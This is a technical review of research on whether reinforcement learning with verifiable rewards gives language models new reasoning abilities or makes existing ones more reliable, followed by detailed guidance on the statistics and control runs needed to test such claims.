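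AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model, a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had failed to solve in 64 attempts. According to Yue and colleagues' project page, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. The ability to solve these problems was therefore not strictly new, though a model that needs thousands of attempts can hardly solve a problem in the everyday sense.

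Yue and colleagues accept that a large enough k would make the comparison meaningless, but reply that the size of the probability matters. Training might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but is very unlikely to find one that the base model produces once in ten billion. They also deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and say that larger models and more data might change the result.

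### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

Pass@256 can fall even when a model solves some new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data and took 256 samples per problem at several checkpoints. On three tests outside the training set (OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and AIME 2025), the base model solved 711 problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

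After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

A problem with a very low success rate may appear gained or lost by chance, because it can produce a correct answer in one set of samples and none in the next. If the success rate hasn't changed, a single correct answer is equally likely to fall in either set, but five correct answers would all fall in the later set only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 21 had just one correct answer and three had five or more.

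The paper's pass@k scores show that the base model solved about 38 more problems on these tests with 256 samples than with 128, so a further 256 samples from the unchanged model would probably have added nearly as many. (The comparison is rough because the base totals in the two analyses differ somewhat.) The 38 problems gained by the end are therefore about what a retest would produce, and they are little evidence of new ability. The 70 gained after two passes are stronger evidence because they are almost twice that number, although improved formatting could account for some of them. An unchanged model would lose about as many problems as it gained, so most of the 152 losses must be real.

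Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame the losses on which problems the training uses. With eight rollouts per problem, ordinary GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves at least once. But a success rate of one in eight already implies a pass@256 of nearly 100%. Further training on such a problem cannot raise that figure, and it can make the model's answers to other problems less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss with almost no reduction in pass@1.

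They also trained a model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, by making its wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version, which gives most weight to rarely solved problems, matched or beat the base model at k = 256 on all four tests in the main comparison. Its lead was at most 0.4 points on three of the tests and ten points, or three problems, on AIME 2025. Each method had only one training run. This is good evidence that training doesn't have to shrink the set of solvable problems, but much weaker evidence that training enlarges it.

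### Can more training reach rarer solutions?

The models in the two long runs above lost the ability to solve some problems as training went on, but other work suggests that training can add abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites two such papers. A 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning, and *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that prolonged training extends what a model can solve. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, training with correct rewards also eventually beat the base model's best of 16 attempts, though 16 is a small k.

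Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this question in a setting where they could calculate the base model's success rate exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often players in the training games switched to the hammer at that point, then trained the models further with GRPO.

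A group of rollouts can teach the switch only if at least one rollout makes it and wins. If a single attempt at problem i does so with probability $q_i$, and each group has N rollouts, the expected number of successful groups over a whole run is

$$\sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big]$$

where the sum covers every group in the run. This number, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted the result well. With about 35 expected successful groups, half the runs learned to switch. With 10, about one run in ten did, and with 80, nine in ten. The total number of attempts was a worse guide, because a second success in the same group adds little.

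When the switch appeared in only one of 232 decisions in the training games, no run learned it with the normal budget, and training made it even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the number the formula predicted. The normal-budget results alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning could not find this behaviour.

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on all nine obstacles in the test or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure from the obstacles where switching had worked. Training can therefore make a model do something on a problem even if it never did so in any rollout on that problem.

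The same formula shows why pass@256 can miss what training might learn. Suppose a base model solves each training problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@256 is 2.5%, so a test would class nearly all the problems as unsolvable. Yet a run of the size that Shao and colleagues used, with 64 questions a step, 16 rollouts each and 300 steps, would produce about 31 successful groups. This is only an illustration, because the threshold of 35 comes from a toy world and its training recipe, and mathematics problems have much less in common with each other than these puzzles do. It suggests that longer training can help or harm depending on whether it supplies new successes or repeats old ones. That might reconcile the conflicting results, but nobody has tested it on the models in this dispute.

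### Two words that recover a trained model's score

Researchers can also test what training adds by making the base model imitate one feature of the trained model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every response and let the base model write the rest. Starting Olmo-3-7B's responses with a full stop and a blank line, then "Okay", raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's responses with "Alright," raised its score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

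The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write and chose the one that led to the most agreement among its sampled answers. The responses became longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Other openings produced even longer responses and lower scores, and "Okay" still helped when they cut all responses to the same length.

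Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability of the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. When the researchers forced the opening from the start of training, further training added little.

The effect comes from the model's earlier training text. In one stage of Olmo's training, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. The researchers reran a shortened version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken". When its responses started with "Chicken", the model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after the same training on the unchanged data. This is unusually direct evidence that the model had the useful behaviour before reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning made the model start it more often.

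A short opening can bring out a large gain in an Olmo 3 base model, but the reward still matters. In the Olmo 3 team's control run, random rewards improved no benchmark. Correct rewards apparently helped the model find the opening that works. However, Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they studied only models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without a supervised stage first.

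Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Method | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

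For the third row, the researchers compared the two models' preferred next tokens at every step. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Starting with "Alright" therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and later choices account for more than half.

Those later choices are hard to imitate. The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but rules that forced "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered the score to between 0.3% and 6.3%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and their benefit depended on where they appeared. Sharpening the base model's probabilities, so that it favoured its own most likely responses, did not help on AIME either.

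The two studies differ in model, training data and response length, so they don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues' training problems may also have taught their model more of what a good opening can't supply.

Zhang and colleagues' results at large k complicate the argument from pass@k. At k = 256, the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, but the mixture of the two reached 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points, while its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 indicates, because training also makes its responses less varied. The mixture runs both models at every step, so each attempt takes more compute. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not prove that training created solutions the base model could not produce.

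### What changes inside the network

Du and colleagues looked for the change inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, or features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on the base model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing in all of them.

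GRPO substantially changed about ten features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Those it strengthened were active at arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. When the researchers added these features to the base model's activity, its score under a strict grader rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The score changed much less under a lenient grader, which ignores the answer's format. The gain they reproduced is therefore mainly in format, although they present it as recovering most of what reinforcement learning adds.

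Longer training had a larger effect, with 2,000 further steps raising the score under the lenient grader from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy substantially, but adding them to the base model recovered little of the gain. Format seems easy to produce by intervening from outside, while the improvement in reasoning seems to depend on a longer chain of computation.

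In the same paper, Du and colleagues directly tested whether newly solved problems had been out of the base model's reach. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they picked 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong with greedy decoding and the trained model got right. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29. But the base model was right in 23.5% of single attempts on these problems, and its pass@8 was 78%. One wrong greedy answer is a weak reason to suspect that a problem is out of reach, and easy word problems are a poor place to look for new abilities. A change from wrong to right is therefore not evidence of a new ability, but we can conclude little from this test about problems that a base model almost never solves.

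### Facts in dispute and a word in dispute

Both sides agree that ordinary RLVR on small open models raises pass@1 far more than pass@256, and that long runs on a narrow set of problems can lower pass@256. They also agree that much of the gain in pass@1 comes from behaviour the base model already shows.

They still disagree about some facts:

- **Longer training:** it lost problems for Yue and colleagues and for Chen, Zheng and colleagues, while *ProRL* reports the opposite.
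- **Newly solved problems:** Chen, Zheng and colleagues take them as proof that RLVR extends what a model can solve, but by the end of training their number is no larger than a retest might produce.
- **The opening of a response:** fixing it recovers nearly all of the gain in some models and about a third in another.

More samples and repeated training runs could settle all three.

No experiment can settle what "new ability" means. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts before training and half the time afterwards. Yue and colleagues would say the base model could already solve it. Someone who allows only ten attempts would say training made the problem solvable. Both accept the same numbers but disagree about how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. Wang, Dravid and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do. Researchers can test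 a claim about new ability only if they specify the number of attempts.

### Why reliability is worth having

Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the k. Researchers have an answer key, but someone with a new problem usually doesn't, so one right answer among 256 is of little use to them. A model that is right most of the time can be used without a key, and taking the most common of several answers makes it more reliable.

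Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task needs 30 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes about one attempt in 800. At 99% per step, it finishes about three in four. The model could already do every step, but now it usually finishes a task it almost always failed before. Someone who tested it only on short problems would see this as more efficient sampling and miss how much more the model can now do.

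When a program can easily check every attempt, as with unit tests, one correct attempt among many is enough. A model that has become more reliable by producing less varied answers may then be the worse choice.

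## How should a claimed gain be tested?

When a paper reports that rewarding correct answers raised a model's MATH-500 score, the gain could instead come from a weak baseline, leaked problems, luck or the training procedure itself. A sound test rules out these explanations one at a time, and several of the steps need no extra training.

### Before the first training run

Researchers should first write down the tests, the main comparison and the training step at which they will stop. Otherwise they can pick the checkpoint that happens to score best, which exaggerates the gain over a base model tested only once. If AIME 2024 scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluation runs, the best of ten equally good checkpoints, each tested once, would on average score about 7 points above their true level.

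*MLToolBench* (2026), a study of models that use software tools to develop machine-learning systems, avoided choosing seeds or checkpoints by their test scores. It tested the final checkpoint of every run, after 100 updates. The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

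Choosing the tests in advance matters for the same reason. If a method has no effect, 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. Researchers who want to report all 12 can use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every pair of models.

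The next step is to tune the base model's prompt, to rule out the possibility that training only made up for a bad one. Researchers choose a short list of prompts, such as the question alone, the chat template and a few solved examples. They try every prompt on both models, using practice problems that aren't in the final test, and then compare the models on the final test, each with its best prompt. Tuning the prompt for only the base model would bias the comparison against training. Publishing the score for every prompt lets readers see whether the gain depends on the choice of prompt.

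Both models also need the same answer extractor, or the measured gain may come from training the model to put its answer where the extractor can find it. Scoring the stored outputs again with a second, broader extractor shows how large this effect is. Lyu recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs, which researchers can measure before training. Liang and colleagues ran a similar check on a reference model before each set of experiments, because a mismatch between training and test formats can ruin the scores even when the training curves look normal.

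To rule out recall of leaked problems, the test should include problems newer than both the base model's release and the reinforcement learning data. The base model has to be tested on them too. Ideally the new problems are about as hard as the old ones, so that a smaller gain doesn't just reflect a harder test.

New problems are scarce, which limits how small a gain such a test can detect. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 problems and the two models partly agree on which are hard. The smallest gain the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per problem and 7.5 points with ten. A single AIME exam, with 30 problems, is much too small for most claims, so researchers should pool several new contests.

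Older tests are still useful if researchers check whether the base model can complete the problems from their opening words. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* adds a control for this check. Given the first 80% of questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% word for word, while a Llama 3 model completed 19.9%. Qwen's high completion rate on MATH-500 therefore doesn't come from being better at completing questions in general. The paper notes, however, that competition problems may be easier to complete than factual questions.

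### Control runs

Testing two further explanations requires training more models. The first control is a run that rewards only the format of answers. If it gains as much as the run that rewards correct answers, the model may have learned only to present its answers properly. But Shao and colleagues found that a format reward can also change how a model solves problems.

The second control is a set of runs that use random rewards but otherwise match the main runs. It tests whether the training procedure alone can produce the gain. The difference in average score between the main runs and these runs is a rough estimate of how much the information in the rewards added.

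Researchers should then repeat the whole comparison on a second model family, in case the gain depends on a tendency of the first, such as its tendency to reason in code. If the first model is Qwen, another size of Qwen or a DeepSeek model built on Qwen is a weak choice, because both share much of the first model's pretraining. With a fully open model such as OLMo, anyone can also search the training data for the test problems. The second model must already solve some of the training problems, or it will earn too few rewards to learn from.

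### How many training runs does each arm need?

A gain from one run may come from a lucky data order or lucky rollouts, so each arm of the experiment needs several runs. (An arm is a group of runs that receive the same treatment.)

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula for the number of runs assumes 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the true difference. The more common target is 80%, which changes the 1.28 in the formula to 0.84. With a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points between runs and a true gain Δ of 2 points, each arm then needs 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5/2)² = 8.8 runs, which rounds up to nine. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same runs, which raises the number to about ten.

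| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 11 runs per arm | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 points | 393 | 99 | 16 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic, because two or three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per arm, which is common in this literature, would detect a true 2-point gain only about a quarter of the time. The observed gain would typically have to exceed 3.4 points to be significant, so studies that found an effect would tend to overestimate it.

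Matching the seeds can reduce the number of runs. Each seed then appears once in every arm, so the models see the training problems in the same order. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of two kinds of agent in a grid world, trained both on the same 30 seeds under a preregistered plan. It gives the formula for matched runs:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\Delta^2},\qquad V=2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

Here *V* is the variance of the difference between two runs with the same seed, and *r* is the correlation between the two arms' scores. The second equation is a standard result that assumes both arms have the same standard deviation. With the values from the example, the comparison needs nine seeds if the scores are uncorrelated and five if the correlation is 0.5.

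For RLVR, the correlation between seed-matched runs may be close to zero, because the two models produce different rollouts after the first few updates and the shared data order matters less and less. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new method with DAPO on three matched seeds. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, and the average lead was 3.15 (95% interval 1.64 to 4.65). Treating the six runs as independent gives a narrower interval, from about 2.4 to 3.9. In the twelve-seed experiment by Liang and colleagues, the published intervals imply that matching reduced the spread for only about half of the methods.

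Matching takes no extra resources and stops researchers from choosing favourable seeds, so it is still worth doing, but a study shouldn't count on it to reduce the number of runs needed. Researchers should also specify in the plan whether the analysis will use the matching. Otherwise, they could choose whichever interval looks better.

### Comparing two models problem by problem

Training seeds and the choice of test problems both add uncertainty to a measured gain. Comparing the models on each problem, instead of comparing only their total scores, reduces the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

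Suppose both models answer the same 500 problems once. The trained model alone solves *b* of them and the base model alone solves *c*. The difference between their scores, and its standard error, are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\Big)}$$

If the models disagree on 10% of the 500 problems, *b* + *c* is 50. For a small difference in accuracy, the standard error is then about √(0.10/500) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the scores as coming from two separate tests would give a standard error of 2.7 points for two models near 75%, almost twice as much.

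A difference of 2.8 points therefore just reaches the edge of the 95% range. At that difference, only the trained model solves 32 of the problems and only the base model solves 18. An exact test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split 50 tosses at least this unevenly, is slightly stricter and requires a split of 33 to 17. The other 450 problems don't help show which model is better, because both models solve them or both fail.

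Two similar models could realistically disagree on 10% of problems, but many pairs disagree more. Wang found that on many tests a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single model's score. For models scoring near 75%, this implies disagreement on about 19% of the problems and a standard error of 1.9 points. A large gain also requires a lot of disagreement. If a model's score rises from 49.4% to 78.5%, the two versions must disagree on at least 29.1% of the problems.

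Averaging several answers per problem reduces the error further. Wang gives an example with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

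These extra answers don't count as extra problems. If a model answers 30 problems 64 times each, the analysis should first average the 64 answers to each problem and then work with the 30 averages. Scores on altered versions of one problem should be averaged in the same way. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as standard errors that ignored the grouping.

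A paired test by problem compares two finished models, so it can't establish that one training recipe is better than another. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one test these pairs produced more significant differences than expected by chance. A study of a recipe should therefore calculate one score per training run and base its main interval on those scores. The comparison by problem is more useful for deciding which of two released models to use, or for checking whether the gain comes mostly from problems that may have leaked.

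### One gain as a series of controls

The published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much these controls can change the apparent gain. The model scored 49.4% when first tested, about 64% in a better test set-up, 70.8% after training with random rewards and 78.5% after training with correct ones.

The 29.1-point gain cannot be divided into 15 points for the set-up, 6 for the training procedure and 8 for the correct answers, because the 64% comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who used a different test set-up from the one behind the other three scores. The table separates the two set-ups. The last score in the right-hand column comes from three models that other groups trained with correct rewards.

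| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Set-up of Shao and colleagues | Set-up of Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| After format rewards | 63.2% | – |
| After random rewards | 70.8% | – |
| After correct rewards | 78.5% | 76.5% to 79.4% |

In the right-hand column, correct rewards added 12.2 to 15.1 points, about half the gain in the left-hand column. Most of the reduction comes from the higher base score in the right-hand column, since the trained models score about the same in both.

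The missing score for random rewards would be the most informative. If the model trained with random rewards scored about 64% in the better set-up, those rewards would have helped no more than a good prompt does. A score near 71% would mean they improved the model more than prompting does, and a score near 77% would mean that training with correct answers added almost nothing beyond random rewards. The published figures are compatible with any of these results.

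Even the 7.7-point difference between random and correct rewards, which comes from a single set-up, could be chance if training runs vary enough. For example, if scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs with correct rewards and 5 points across runs with random rewards, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of 5.2 points, and a 7.7-point difference could easily arise by chance. A study would then need about six runs of each kind to detect a true difference of that size with 80% power.

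All of these scores are on MATH-500, so they don't control for leakage. A complete series would repeat both columns on new problems of similar difficulty.

### What to keep on a small budget

One training run in Shao and colleagues' set-up took about a day on eight GPUs. Testing nine seeds for each of three rewards on two models would take 54 runs, or about 10,000 GPU-hours. Few academic groups can use that much compute to check one claim.

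The steps that need no training should stay in every study. Writing a plan is free, and testing a few prompts, rescoring the outputs and adding new problems cost little compared with a training run. After that, the best use of the money depends on the claim:

- **RLVR raises a model's score.** The expected gain is usually large, so two or three seeds may be enough. The random-reward control and the second model family are worth more than extra seeds.
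- **A new variant beats ordinary GRPO.** The expected difference is often only a point or two, so most of the budget should go on seeds. The rest should go on finding a good learning rate for the GRPO baseline. If both methods use the same correct rewards, a random-reward run says little about the difference between them.
- **A reward works without correct answers.** This covers methods that reward a model for its own confidence or for agreeing with its majority answer. Random and format rewards are the essential controls here, because a method that only matches them has not shown that its reward contains useful information.

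With ten runs to test the first kind of claim, a reasonable plan would be to train the main model three times with correct rewards, three times with random rewards and once with format rewards. The remaining three runs could go to another model family, two with correct rewards and one with random rewards. If correct-reward and random-reward runs both had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing them on the main model would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 4.5 points, so the plan can't support a claim about one or two points. Random-reward runs probably vary more than that, so the detectable difference would be even larger.

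Testing on a smaller model also saves money. Twelve seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model plus one run on a larger model provide better evidence about the recipe than two runs on the larger model alone. But the small-model result may not hold at the larger size, and the single large run would reveal only a big discrepancy.

### What released checkpoints and outputs let others check

A group that can't run every control can let others add some of them. If it publishes each model's response to each problem, anyone can rescore the answers with another extractor, compare the models problem by problem and look for responses that hit the token limit. Wang could compare so many pairs of models because many benchmark developers had released results for individual questions. Wang recommends that they include several answers per question, so that others can distinguish the error due to sampling answers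 from the error due to the choice of questions.

The outputs are large, but analysing them takes little computing power. In Lyu's study, all the work after the models had written their answers ran on a laptop. The release includes a cryptographic hash, a short code for checking whether a file has been changed, for each of 264 output files. Only eight of the files fitted within the paper's hosting site's limit. The others are available on request, but a public archive would be more reliable.

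To test how a model responds to a different prompt or a later contest, others need its trained weights, not just its outputs. The Spurious Rewards project has released trained models, so anyone with a few GPUs could run them in the set-up of Hochlehnert and colleagues and help fill the gaps in the table above. Releasing the models from control runs matters as much as releasing the best one, because a gain is a difference between models. Intermediate checkpoints would also let readers check whether the result depends on when training stopped.

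*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used released checkpoints to retest 14 published scores in one set-up, with 32 answers per problem. Eight of the published scores were higher than the new ones and six were lower. The largest drop was for Open-RS3 on AIME 2024, from 46.7% to 30.9%. On AMC 2023, the score of one of Nvidia's small models rose from 79.3% to 85.7%. The comparison shows how much scores depend on the set-up, but all 14 are for trained models, so measuring how much the gains changed would also require the base models' scores in the same set-up.

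### Published standards

The same paper proposes a minimum standard for RLVR research, the closest thing this literature has to a reporting standard of its own. It asks for three groups of controls:

- **Equal testing budgets:** the base and trained models get the same number of attempts. The study plots accuracy against that number and reports the mean and spread over at least three seeds.
- **Abstention and calibration:** the study reports how often each model declines to answer, how accurate both are on the questions that both attempted, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If a language model grades the answers, the study also varies the grading prompt.
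- **Contamination:** the study checks each test for leaked problems and includes at least one test that shows no sign of them.

The standard doesn't specify whether the three seeds are for training or for evaluation. It also doesn't require a random-reward control or a second model family, both of which Shao and colleagues recommend. A study that used only Qwen models and whose gain came entirely from the training procedure could meet the standard.

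The evidence for tracking abstention is also indirect. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. But a model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions left 76 unanswered, so training on long reasoning could explain the change without reinforcement learning. Reporting abstentions still takes little effort and would reveal a gain that comes from guessing more often.

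Miller suggests that every comparison include the number of problems, the paired difference with its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code, prompts and outputs, and provide their own evaluation software that others can run unchanged.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted voluntary guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models, and asked for comments until March 31, 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice announcing the draft, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

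In a second NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. To estimate both, they use generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. They applied the method to 22 leading models on three tests and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. RLVR researchers could add a term for the training run to analyze variation from seeds and problems together.

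NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July 2026. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, so it gives no guidance on how to tell whether a higher score came from the reward, the prompt or chance.
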